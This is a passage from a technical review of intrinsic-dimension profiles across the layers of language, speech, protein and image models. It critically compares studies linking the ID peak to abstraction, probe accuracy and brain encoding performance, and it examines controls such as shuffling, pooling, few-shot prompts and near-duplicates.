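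This explanation fits other results that Cheng and colleagues report. After the peak, the neighbours of each input keep changing while probe accuracy stays level, so the two kinds of test can give different results. In image models, however, their results roughly agree. Valeriani and colleagues cite earlier work that used linear classifiers to find class information in the middle layers of iGPT, and their own neighbour test also gives the highest scores to layers near the middle.

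The definition of the peak may explain some of the rest. Cheng and colleagues count some layers after the maximum as part of the peak, so a property that emerges in those layers, where the ID is already falling, would support both accounts.

Applying both tests to both kinds of cloud in one language model would separate these explanations, but neither group did this. For now, the classifier explanation seems the most plausible, because it allows both groups' measurements to be correct. Brain recordings are also inconclusive. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* reports that the layers at the peak best predict brain responses to language, but in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, the layers that best predict brain responses to pictures come just after the last high-dimensional phase.

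### Answers that become readable after the peak

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) examines when a model's answer to a multiple-choice question becomes readable. It covers 28 models, including some from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. The questions test knowledge of science and other subjects, causal reasoning, sentiment, news topics and grammar.

The method needs no trained probe. A language model normally turns its final vector $z$ into a score for every token in its vocabulary by normalising the vector and multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$:

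$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(z).$$

The study applies this step to the last token's vector at every layer and records how often the result is the correct option letter.

In the Llama models, accuracy improves suddenly after a sharp peak in ID. The pattern is clearest on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, where accuracy jumps as the ID drops. On science questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, the ID curve is flatter, but accuracy still rises most steeply after the peak. The ID curve has a hump only where accuracy rises well above the baseline. Across all the models and datasets, the ID mostly lies between 5 and 37, while the vectors have 768 to 4,096 entries.

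These peaks differ somewhat from the ones Cheng and colleagues measured. The study profiles both the hidden representations and the outputs of the feed-forward networks, which are only the part that each layer adds. Its summary figure links the jump in accuracy to a sharp peak in the hidden representations, but its detailed results describe the ID of the hidden representations as changing smoothly and find the sharp peaks in the feed-forward outputs. The accuracy figures come from the hidden representations, so the match in timing is partly between two different sets of vectors.

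The order of events also changes with the task. The study tested Pythia models on sums and products of a number from 0 to 99 and a number from 1 to 50. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise right after the ID of the hidden representations reached a low point, not after a peak, so a peak is not a general sign that the model is about to settle on an answer. These prompts differ only in two numbers and an operation, so they may not need the expansion that varied text produces.

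The last layer's ID is not a reliable guide to accuracy either. Within the Llama family, models with a lower ID tended to be more accurate, but the correlation varied widely in strength between datasets and disappeared when only models that beat the baseline were compared. In convolutional image classifiers, by contrast, ID and accuracy were strongly correlated.

The study calls its evidence correlational and treats the order of the peak and the jump as only a weak hint of a causal link. A simpler explanation for the jump is that it marks the point where the model converts an answer into a token, which would naturally come after the layers where syntax and meaning become recoverable. Applying the output step to a middle layer reveals only information already in the form that step needs, so a trained probe might recover the answer several layers earlier.

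The study also found that larger models tend to reach their ID peak earlier. This fits the correlation between early peaks and low surprisal and is based on many more models than that correlation, although size is only a rough stand-in for quality.

### A phase or only its onset

In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy on the abstract tasks rises until some point within the peak and then stays about level, so the layers after the peak do nearly as well as those inside it. Cheng and colleagues describe the peak as an approximate borderline between layers that do poorly and layers that do fairly well. These results are evidence that something begins around the peak, but a phase would also require something to end when the ID falls.

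Two measurements do show the phase ending after the peak. Word content becomes easier to recover again, probably because the model is preparing to produce a particular word, and the neighbours of each input change less from layer to layer. Both results support a distinct stretch of layers, but they concern surface information and the arrangement of points, so they do not show that abstraction is confined to the peak. OLMo complicates this further because its accuracy on some tasks has another high point near the output, around its second ID peak.

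Baroni and colleagues looked for more specific signs of grammar by comparing the ID of two sets of 50,000 matched sentences. Sentences in the first set joined four clauses with "and", beginning, for example, "Quinn is rejoicing and the surgeon is doubting". The second set replaced "and" with "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. The two ID curves overlap in the early layers and separate at or just before the peak in five of the six models, and considerably earlier in Qwen-2.5. From then on, the nested sentences have the higher ID, even beyond the peak, so the separation is again the onset of a lasting difference.

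Information imbalance between the two sets changes at about the same depth. In five of the six models, the nested sentences begin to predict the neighbours of the flat ones better than the flat ones predict theirs. This makes sense if the model encodes their structure, since the nested version also specifies what Quinn is rejoicing about. The effect is small, as $\Delta$ stays at or below about 0.1 in both directions for most of the network.

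In another contrast, sentences such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" separate the subject from its verb, which makes them harder to read than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder sentences have higher ID before the peak, but the difference then disappears, and in four of the six models it reverses. Baroni and colleagues think the early difference comes from matching subjects with verbs, which depends more on individual words than building nested structure does. Even so, the models respond to a grammatical difference before the peak, so not all grammatical processing can begin there.

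With four nested clauses, the difference in ID is clear in all six models. It is weaker with three and slight or absent with two. Few ordinary passages contain four nested clauses, so processing deep nesting probably explains little of the peak that the same models show on Wikipedia text.

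## Evidence from brain recordings

Researchers can use brain recordings to study what a layer's vectors contain without the labels that probes need. If the vectors contain the information a listener gets from speech, they should help predict the listener's brain activity.

### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a linear map from a layer's hidden representations to the activity recorded at one place in the brain. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), that place is a voxel, a cube of tissue a few millimetres wide, and the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen there about every two seconds. While a person in the scanner listens to a story, the scanner records their brain activity. Researchers run the language model on a transcript of the story, record the layer's vector at each word, and resample the vectors to match the scanner's timing. Because blood flow lags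 behind neural activity, they predict each measurement from the vectors 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier.

With vectors of 4,096 numbers and four delays, each voxel needs 16,384 weights, so an ordinary regression could fit a lot of noise. Ridge regression penalises large weights. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(y_t - x_t^\top w\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the voxel's signal at time $t$, $x_t$ contains the delayed vectors and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Encoding performance is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals for stories that played no part in the fitting. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve that one can compare with the ID profile.

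The middle layers of language models usually predict brain activity better than the last layers. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) credits Toneva and Wehbe with first showing this, and *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) reports the same for people in conversation, both when they speak and when they listen. If models predict brain activity because the brain also predicts the next word, as one popular explanation holds, the last layers should do best, since they are closest to the model's own prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) lists three possible reasons for the middle layers' advantage: they may make the most brain-like predictions, they may contain the richest linguistic features, or they may simply have more dimensions for a linear map to use.

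### Composition, then prediction

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, compared encoding performance with intrinsic dimension at each layer. They used recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of English podcast stories, which gave about 33,000 measurements per voxel. The models were Pythia-6.9B and three sizes of OPT. They estimated dimension from the last-token representations of 10,000 ordinary 20-word passages instead of the podcasts, so that it would describe how a layer processes language in general.

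The table shows the correlation across layers between each measure of dimension and encoding performance, averaged over voxels.

| Measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID (GRIDE) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| PCA, 99% of variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The correlations with ID are high, but those with the PCA dimension are equally high on average, so these results don't single out ID as the property that matters. The participation ratio fails only in Pythia, where it mostly increases with depth instead of peaking.

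Cheng and Antonello propose that a language model works in two phases. In the composition phase, it combines words into an increasingly rich representation, and both intrinsic dimension and encoding performance rise. Both fall in the prediction phase, when the model uses that representation to predict the next token.

To separate composition from next-word prediction, they measured how well each layer predicts the next token. They fitted a linear map from the layer's vectors to those of the last layer, applied the model's usual output step and calculated the surprisal. In OPT-1.3B, surprisal starts to drop sharply at layer 17, where encoding performance peaks. After that layer, predictions of brain responses get worse as next-token prediction improves. The transition is more gradual in Pythia. Linear CKA also shows a boundary near the intrinsic dimension peak, with the layers before it unlike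 those after it.

The two curves grow together across checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from 1,000 to 143,000 training steps. The best layer for predicting brain activity moves towards the input during training, and both peaks end up at about layer 13 of 32. Cheng and Antonello conclude that training compresses the composition phase into fewer layers, though this evidence comes from a single training run. They also say that the best layer comes earlier in larger models, but in later measurements of three OPT models, its relative depth increases with model size, from 0.67 to 0.71 to 0.73.

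### Adding speech models and electrodes

Cheng and Antonello extended the work with Aditya Vaidya in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. They tested six language models and three speech models. WavLM learns by filling in hidden stretches of speech and removing noise, and Whisper learns to transcribe speech. The researchers used only Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound before the decoder writes the text. They estimated the speech models' ID on 10,000 audiobook clips of up to 20 seconds.

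The researchers used fMRI recordings from three people and electrocorticography (ECoG) recordings from nine people who listened to the same 30-minute podcast. ECoG records electrical activity through electrodes on the brain's surface, with much finer time resolution than fMRI. For each electrode, the researchers fitted a separate encoding model at each of 128 time offsets, from two seconds before a word to two seconds after it, and kept the best one.

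The table gives the GRIDE scale $k$, the layers where the curves peak, and Spearman's correlation across layers between ID and encoding performance. An asterisk marks correlations the researchers report as significant at the 5% level.

| Model (layers) | $k$ | ID peak | Best layer, fMRI | Best layer, ECoG | $\rho$, fMRI | $\rho$, ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M (12) | 64 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.90* | 0.97* |
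| OPT-1.3B (24) | 32 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 0.82* | 0.97* |
| OPT-13B (40) | 32 | 25 | 29 | 24 | 0.85* | 0.82* |
| Pythia-160M (12) | 128 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.83* |
| Pythia-410M (24) | 128 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.91* | 0.88* |
| Pythia-6.9B (32) | 16 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 0.94* | 0.88* |
| WavLM-base-plus (12) | 2, then 1 | 9 | 10 | 7 | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| WavLM-large (24) | 2, then 1 | 20 | 19 | 22 | 0.90* | 0.42* |
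| Whisper-large encoder (32) | 16 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 0.97* | 0.64* |

The layer that best predicts brain activity is always within four layers of the ID peak. Across all layers of all nine models, the correlation between ID and prediction performance is 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for ECoG, after dividing each ID by the logarithm of the vector length. The researchers call WavLM-base-plus the only exception and attribute its result to low-level similarity with the auditory cortex, but the fMRI correlation for Pythia-160M is also weak. Whisper's value is uncertain because the paper gives 0.97 in one table and 0.84 in another.

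The scale settings also complicate interpretation. Halving or doubling $k$ mostly leaves the peak near the same layer, but the WavLM profiles switch from $k=2$ to $k=1$ after the first third of the layers. Noise affects the estimate more at smaller scales, so the switch itself could raise the estimate there. For the Pythia checkpoints, $k$ varies between 16 and 64, which makes their peak heights harder to compare.

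### Correlations between humps

Two curves that both rise and fall with depth will correlate even if they are unrelated. If one quantity peaks at layer 12 of 24 and another at layer 14, and both decline symmetrically on either side, their rank correlation is about 0.86, well within the range of values in the table.

Neighbouring layers are also not independent observations, because each layer adds to the previous layer's vector. 24 layers therefore contain much less evidence than 24 unrelated measurements. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used permutation tests for significance, but they do not describe a test that preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so their p-values are probably too small.

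The comparison with surprisal does not solve this problem. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts encoding performance from ID and surprisal together, standardising both and allowing for differences between models. For fMRI, a one standard deviation increase in ID went with a 0.63 standard deviation increase in encoding performance, while surprisal had almost no effect ($p = 0.99$). For ECoG, the coefficients were 0.97 for ID and 0.26 for surprisal. But surprisal in the language models falls steadily from the first layer to the last, so it can't match encoding performance that peaks in the middle layers. Many other quantities that peak there would also have beaten it. The result is good evidence that next-word prediction doesn't explain which layer is best, but much weaker evidence that ID does.

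A fairer test is to treat each model as one observation and check whether the depths of the two peaks are correlated across models. In Pythia-160M, the ID peak and the best fMRI layer are both at a relative depth of 0.33, while in Whisper they are at 0.94 and 1.00. Across the nine models in the table, the ordinary correlation between the relative depths of the two peaks is about 0.95 for fMRI and 0.90 for ECoG. This calculation avoids the dependence between layers, and a tendency for both peaks to fall in the middle layers cannot explain the correlation. However, the nine models belong to only four families, and most of the agreement comes from differences between families. Within OPT, the ID peak is relatively earlier in the larger models, while the best fMRI layer is slightly later.

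The Pythia-6.9B checkpoints provide another control, because the architecture stays the same while the peaks move. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* reports a correlation of 0.96 between intrinsic dimension and fMRI performance across layers and checkpoints, and 0.64 for ECoG. Anything that grows during training would contribute to these correlations, so the agreement between the peaks' positions at the end of training is more informative.

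### Whether dimension itself improves prediction

ID could also match encoding performance simply because a regression predicts better from vectors that vary in more ways. To test this, the researchers gave each word a random vector and passed it through random wave-like functions, which produced feature sets with 128 to 2,048 entries. Sets with higher ID predicted fMRI better, but performance levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 once the ID passed 150. The best layers of the trained models had lower ID and reached correlations above 0.1.

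High dimension alone is therefore not enough. But random vectors contain no information about what words mean, so the experiment doesn't show that the useful information is abstract. Fixed word vectors, which represent meaning but ignore context, would have been a stricter comparison.

Differences between brain regions support the same conclusion. In OPT-1.3B, encoding performance follows ID closely in most well-predicted voxels, but not near the primary auditory cortex, which handles basic properties of sound. If extra dimensions simply helped the regression, they should help there too. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist after dimensionality reduction, so they are not an artefact of long vectors.

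Voxels that are easier to predict also have a stronger link with intrinsic dimension (a correlation of 0.58 in one person's fMRI data). This is less informative because noise makes voxels harder to predict and also blurs any pattern across layers.

ID could still follow some third property that predicts brain responses. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello accept this possibility and regard high ID as a symptom of rich linguistic features. In their probing tests, semantic properties are easiest to recover near the ID peak. However, they did not include probe accuracy in the regression with ID and surprisal. Including it would show whether ID helps predict brain responses beyond what the measured linguistic content predicts.

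### Training a model on brain responses

Brain-tuning means training a model further to predict brain recordings. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning* applied the technique to three families of speech models and found better alignment with brain regions that process meaning. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tuned WavLM-base-plus through its ninth layer, separately for each of three fMRI subjects. Afterwards, the model predicted brain responses better, a linear probe recovered more about the meaning of the current word, and its intrinsic dimension was higher.

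This result shows that training for brain prediction can raise ID, but not that higher ID improves brain prediction, because the researchers changed the training target rather than controlling ID directly. WavLM-base-plus is also the model in which ID and encoding performance were unrelated across layers, so the result may not explain why the two are related in language models.

In a comparison run, the researchers trained the same layer to match Llama-3-8B's representations of the same speech. Brain prediction and semantic content improved again, but ID did not rise, so neither improvement requires higher ID. This conflicts with the claim in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* that high ID is necessary for strong brain prediction, at least if the claim applies to improvements within a model. Something specific to the brain recordings may have raised ID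 in the earlier run, perhaps their mixture of sound, meaning and noise. Tuning on recordings paired with the wrong stories would help to separate these possibilities.

### Brain data that do not follow the ID profile

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that neither ID nor surprisal matched the curve of encoding performance across layers. They used brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Their main model was multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its middle layers predicted brain activity best, but its ID peaked at layer 10.

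This is a weak test of the earlier result because there was little variation between layers to explain. Most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most of the 416 brain regions. Unlike the earlier study, Yang and colleagues applied TwoNN to clouds of individual tokens, gave the model only one sentence of context at a time and averaged the fMRI signal over whole regions. They also analysed GPT-2 and Mistral, which, like OPT and Pythia, predict the next token, but did not compare those models' ID with encoding performance.

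Yang and colleagues also found that FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, predicted brain activity at least as well as multilingual BERT. This result is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on abstraction. Context still contributed something, since BERT's last layer explained activity in 46 regions that its input layer could not, and the researchers note that the story's simple grammar may have reduced the advantage of context. Even so, individual word meanings seem to account for much of the match with the brain, and a model can represent those without analysing a sentence.

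The layer that matches best can also differ between brain regions. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, eight people looked at photographs, and language models processed captions of them. The study tested whether captions that a layer represents as similar describe photographs that produce similar brain responses. In the text-embedding model Qwen3 Embedding, layer 24, just after the last stretch of high ID, best matched regions that respond to faces and bodies, while layer 31 best matched regions that respond to places. A model's ID profile does not depend on the brain region, so it cannot explain this difference.

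## What changes when the input, the pooling or the training changes

Changing the text, the choice of points or the amount of training, one at a time, shows what the ID peak depends on.

### Shuffled text

Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each text collection, cut them into sequences of 20 as before and ran these through the same five models. The ID stayed low at all layers, with at most a small remnant of the peak. A trained model and realistic word frequencies, which shuffling preserves, are therefore not enough to produce the peak. Linear dimension may respond differently to shuffling.

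Shuffling words across a whole collection removes more than grammar. Twenty consecutive words of shuffled WikiText come from many different articles, so they no longer share a topic. Names and fixed phrases also break up, and the models saw little or no such text in training. Any of these differences could lower the ID. Shuffling words only within each sequence would preserve its topic, and replacing its nouns and verbs with random ones would preserve most of its grammar. Together, these controls could show whether the peak depends on grammar, topic or both.

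A simpler explanation for the low ID of shuffled text is also possible. Sequences can stop anywhere, so a common word such as "the" ends about as many ordinary sequences as shuffled ones. In ordinary text, the model adds a lot of information from the context to the last word's vector, which moves the vectors for "the" apart in many directions. If the model adds less from a shuffled context, these vectors stay closer together and vary in fewer directions. The peak would then reflect how much information the model takes from the context, but not whether that information concerns grammar, topic or something else.

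The comparison also has a technical weakness, because Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood scale $k$ separately for ordinary and shuffled text. The table gives both values, with ordinary text first.

| Model | BookCorpus | The Pile | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32, 128 | 64, 128 | 64, 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 64, 128 | 128, 256 | 64, 32 |
| OLMo-7B | 32, 8 | 32, 128 | 32, 16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 16, 16 | 32, 16 | 16, 16 |
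| Pythia-6.9B | 32, 32 | 32, 64 | 32, 16 |

The choice of $k$ probably doesn't explain the missing peak on shuffled text. A larger $k$ often lowers the ID estimate, but $k$ is larger for shuffled text in only six of the 15 combinations, smaller in six and the same in three. In OPT it is never larger, and ID is still low on shuffled text.

The choice of scale $k$ could still affect how large the drop appears. Cheng and colleagues found that halving or doubling $k$ barely changed the estimates for ordinary text, but some pairs in the table differ in $k$ by a factor of four. Plotting both kinds of text at the same set of scales would show whether it does.

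### Unfamiliar text and longer text

The ID peak for BookCorpus is lower than for the other collections but still clearly higher than for shuffled text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that BookCorpus has a low ID because it is unfamiliar to the models. If so, shuffled text may be an extreme case of unfamiliar text.

Variety could also explain the difference. Passages from the novels probably resemble each other more than passages from a mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers, so their representations may spread out in fewer directions. Testing familiar text on a single subject would help separate the two explanations, because a low peak would point to variety and a high one to familiarity.

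Sequence length mattered less, with similar results for 20 and 128 tokens. Cheng and colleagues conclude that 20 tokens cover the span of context that these vectors typically encode. The similarity also makes it unlikely that the peak is a side effect of using short fragments.

### Checkpoints saved during training

Across saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the ID increases at every layer as training proceeds, and the curve becomes more peaked until it reaches its final shape at step 143,000. Cheng and colleagues also report that untrained models have no peak. The earliest Pythia checkpoint for which they list a scale is step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training.

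For that checkpoint they used $k=4$ on the Pile and WikiText, compared with 32 or 64 for the later checkpoints. Noise tends to inflate estimates at small $k$, so the difference in scale is more likely to hide some of the growth than to create it.

Valeriani and colleagues did the same for a protein model and an image model. The table summarises how the profiles change.

| Model | Before training | Early in training | Later in training |
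|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650M | No early peak | By step 10,000, a peak forms in the early layers and the other layers still look untrained | By step 30,000, the plateau has dropped substantially, and the last layers are rising towards the input's ID |
| iGPT-L | Flat profile | By step 130,000, the first peak has formed | A valley forms at a relative depth of 0.4 and a second peak appears in the last third |

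Between training steps 30,000 and 500,000, the ESM-2 profile changes only slightly, with the peak growing and the plateau dropping a little further.

In all three models, the peak depends on training, but the effect on other layers differs. Training raises the ID throughout Pythia but lowers it in the middle layers of ESM-2. Training a transformer therefore does not always produce a valley, which fits the finding that language models often lack a deep one.

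Valeriani and colleagues link the emergence of abstract content in ESM-2 to the later compression of the plateau. If they are right, the peak can exist for thousands of training steps before the model represents remote homology well, so it would be at most an early step towards abstraction. For Pythia, the growth of the peak is compatible with an abstraction phase but doesn't distinguish it from other explanations, because nearly everything a model can do improves during training.

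### Averaging tokens or taking the last one

In ESM-2, every token can draw on the whole protein, so no single token is the obvious one to use, and averaging over tokens is a natural choice. In iGPT and the language models, only the last token can reflect the whole input. Researchers can use that token or average over all of them, but the two methods produce point clouds that contain different information.

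At the input, before attention has added any context, last-token vectors for the same word are identical, apart from position information in models such as OPT. The cloud therefore has about as many distinct points as there are different final words. An average over the input vectors already reflects all the words in the sequence, though not their order, whereas last-token vectors gain information about the other words layer by layer. This could be why the intrinsic dimension of averaged clouds tends to peak in earlier layers.

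Averaging also changes which differences determine the nearest neighbours. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of two parts. One part is shared by the whole text and varies between texts in 5 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. The other belongs to the individual token and varies in 50 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The average squared distance between the last tokens of two texts is then 100.4, of which the shared part contributes only 0.4. Averaging 400 tokens whose individual parts are independent cancels most of the individual variation, so the average squared distance drops to 0.65, while the shared part still contributes 0.4. Nearest neighbours among the averages would therefore mostly depend on the shared part, and the estimated ID would probably be much lower.

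Real tokens are not independent, so the effect would be weaker in practice. Still, averaging favours what stays constant across a sequence, such as a text's topic or a protein's family. This may partly explain why Valeriani and colleagues found abstract content where the ID is low.

Valeriani and colleagues recorded the vectors after the normalisation step at the start of each block, whereas Cheng and colleagues recorded them before it. Normalisation brings the vectors to similar lengths, so it can change which ones are neighbours.

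### The tokens of a single prompt

Viswanathan and colleagues profiled within-prompt clouds, using the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 Pile texts. They used the same models as Cheng and colleagues, except OLMo-7B. These clouds also have an ID peak in the early to middle layers, but shuffling raises the peak instead of removing it.

One experiment varied the amount of disorder by cutting one text into equal blocks, from 256 tokens down to a single token, and shuffling them. In Llama-3, the peak in intrinsic dimension grew as the blocks got smaller. Averaged over all 2,244 texts, the peak was also higher for fully shuffled text than for the originals. Two other estimators gave the same result.

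In a further test on WikiText, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the word order but replaced between 10% and 100% of the words with random, unrelated ones. The average intrinsic dimension across layers increased with each step, and the difference was already clear at 10%. They say that this test preserves the syntactic skeleton, but this can be roughly true only when few words change, because at 100% nothing of the original sentence remains.

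A simplified model shows how shuffling can have opposite effects on the two kinds of cloud. Write the vector of token $j$ in text $i$ as

$$h_{ij} = a_i + b_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is what all tokens of the text share and $b_{ij}$ is specific to one token. Within a single text, the difference between two vectors is $b_{ij} - b_{ij'}$, because $a_i$ cancels. The ID of a within-prompt cloud therefore reflects only how the tokens differ from each other. In a coherent text, recurring people, objects and topics limit these differences, and shuffling removes that limit.

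In a last-token cloud, every point comes from a different text, so $a_i$ does not cancel. Coherent texts differ in topic, structure and likely continuation, and a trained model can represent all of these differences. Shuffling the tokens removes much of this information, and therefore many of the ways in which the points could differ.

The two experiments also shuffled words differently. Cheng and colleagues shuffled them across a whole collection, while Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled them within each text. Cheng and colleagues used sequences of 20 words, and Viswanathan and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens. The type of cloud may therefore not explain all of the contrast.

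Text without grammar or sense produces a higher peak in a within-prompt cloud than normal text does, so a high peak there cannot be a sign of successful abstraction. Papers that cite peaks in both kinds of cloud as evidence for one abstraction phase are combining results that this most basic control changes in opposite directions.

### ID and surprisal within a prompt

Texts that are harder for a model to predict have a higher within-prompt ID. Viswanathan and colleagues found a high positive correlation between a text's average surprisal and the logarithm of its ID in all four models, beginning in the early layers. For last-token clouds, Cheng and colleagues had found a weak link in the opposite direction, with lower surprisal where the ID peak was higher. These results do not conflict, because Viswanathan and colleagues compared texts within a model, while Cheng and colleagues compared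 combinations of models and text collections.

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation through the model's output step. In that step, the softmax function turns the score of each word in the vocabulary into a probability. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and averaged over a long text it is close to the surprisal. In their toy case, all possible sets of probabilities over $D$ words are equally likely, and the expected entropy is

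$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{D}.$$

This is 1.93 for 10 words and 3.28 for 40, and for large $D$ it grows like the logarithm of $D$. In Llama-3, the correlation between the logarithm of the scores' ID and the entropy is 0.6.

But the output step alone cannot produce this correlation. Doubling every score leaves the ID unchanged but makes the predictions more confident, which lowers the entropy. ID and entropy can therefore vary separately, so their correlation must depend on how trained models represent real text. Repetition is a likely common cause, because a text that repeats the same words and phrases is easy to predict and its tokens have similar vectors.

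The ID profile of a prompt also indicates what kind of text it is. A linear classifier given only the ID profile distinguished malicious from harmless prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens with 90 to 94% accuracy on three datasets. The harmless examples in one dataset came from the Pile, so the classifier may have learned to tell instructions from documents rather than harmful requests from harmless ones.

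### Function words and content words

A within-prompt cloud mixes different kinds of words. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) estimated the ID separately for eight parts of speech in 539 documents from the Pile. They adapted ABIDE, the estimator that chooses a neighbourhood size for each point. To get the estimate for nouns, for example, they averaged the neighbour counts only over nouns, but the neighbours could be any kind of word. The estimate therefore describes the surroundings of nouns in the full cloud, not a separate cloud of nouns.

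One study tested two encoders (ModernBERT and BigBird), which use the context on both sides of a word, and two decoders (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B), which use only the context before it. It concludes that the intrinsic dimension of function words, such as "the", "she" and "of", rises and falls earlier than that of content words, such as nouns and verbs. The study's explanation is that a function word first needs a flexible representation because it can enter many grammatical relations, and that this representation contracts once the model has identified which relation applies.

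The individual profiles are less regular than this summary. In Gemma, function words peak at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peak later. In Llama, all classes peak at layer 15, but prepositions also peak at layer 4, and pronouns and determiners such as "the" peak again at layer 19. In BigBird, the ID of pronouns and determiners falls over the first half of the network, then peaks at layer 13 with the other classes. A single ID peak for a whole prompt can therefore combine several peaks at different depths.

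Vallisa and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise function words from how a token's local ID and neighbours change across layers. With data from all four models combined, the classifier was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% when they scrambled each token's measurements. They conclude that the geometry encodes a token's grammatical role independently of which word it is.

Repetition could also explain the difference. A document of 1,200 words may contain "the" seventy times but most of its nouns only once or twice, so the nearest neighbours of "the" in the early layers are probably other copies of "the". The classifier could then recognise function words by how often they recur. Osman and colleagues found that repetition can reverse a similar comparison between nouns and prepositions. Comparing function words with nouns that recur equally often would show how much of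 the difference is grammatical.

Another result from Vallisa and colleagues supports the view that low ID marks abstract content. Using 928 medical abstracts, they tried to predict each text's specialty from the average vector of its words in a single class, such as function words. In both encoders, accuracy was higher at layers where the ID of that class was lower, and the link was strongest for function words. Words like "the" and "of" have no medical meaning by themselves, so the information about the topic in their vectors must have come from the surrounding words. Vallisa and colleagues left the decoders out of this test, so it does not show whether the same is true of models like those in which Cheng and colleagues found the abstraction phase.

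### Few-shot examples and fine-tuning

Changing the prompt or the model's weights also changes the profile, even when the questions stay the same. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured last-token clouds for 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from MMLU. They compared prompts containing only the question (0-shot) with prompts that began with up to five solved examples (few-shot). They also fine-tuned each model on similar questions (1,439 for Llama-3-8B) and tested it 0-shot. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, estimated with GRIDE at $k=16$.

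| Setting | Highest ID | Clusters before the peak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-shot | 14 | Below 40 | 62.1% |
| 5-shot | 16.5 | 60 to 70 | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no examples | 21 | Below 40 | 64.8% |

The ID peaks near layer 16 in every setting, then falls sharply over the next three layers. It peaked at the same depth on a second set of about 6,700 questions. Fine-tuning raised the peak by half on the same prompts but improved accuracy by less than three percentage points. The five examples improved accuracy slightly more but raised the peak much less. The height of the peak is therefore a poor guide to how well a model performs a task.

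Doimo and colleagues grouped the representations of questions into clusters by finding regions of high density, then compared the clusters with the subjects of the questions. They used an index that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, before the peak in intrinsic dimension, the index rose from below 0.27 with no examples in the prompt to 0.82 with five. At layer 4, 75 of the 77 clusters consisted mostly of questions on a single subject. Fine-tuning mainly affected the layers after the peak, where it produced a few large clusters of questions with the same answer letter.

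Doimo and colleagues interpret the early clusters as evidence that examples help the model identify the subject. But the pool contained only five examples per subject. If each prompt used examples from its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all 5-shot prompts on that subject contained the same five questions in varying order, and the clusters could reflect this shared text. Exact repetition is a weaker explanation for why related subjects, such as physics and chemistry, also ended up near each other, although these subjects share vocabulary. Drawing different examples for each question would be a better test.

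Llama-2-7B, the least accurate of the six models, has no ID peak on these questions. Its clusters still change in the middle of the network, much as they do in the other models, so on this task the change from grouping by subject to producing an answer does not require a peak.

### Templates, duplicates and clusters

Intrinsic dimension depends on both the model and the dataset. Some features of a dataset can change it substantially even though they reveal little about how the model processes language.

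Question-answering prompts, for example, usually follow a template that ends with the same words, so every point in the cloud may start from the same token. The cloud is then almost a single point at the input, and attention introduces all the differences between prompts. This could be why the ID in Llama-3-8B is only 2.5 on MMLU after the first attention step. Part of the later rise would come from moving the question's content to the last token, regardless of how the model processes that content.

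Near-duplicates can greatly lower the estimate. In a 30-dimensional cloud, the average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is 1/30, or 0.033. If 1% of the points have a near-copy a hundred times closer than their next neighbour, $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is $\ln 100$, or 4.6, for those points, and the average rises to 0.079. The maximum-likelihood TwoNN estimate then falls from 30 to about 13. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios mostly removes the problem, and GRIDE with a large $k$ is hardly affected by a single near-copy of each point. Neither remedy helps if most points have many near-copies, as when a common word ends hundreds of sequences.

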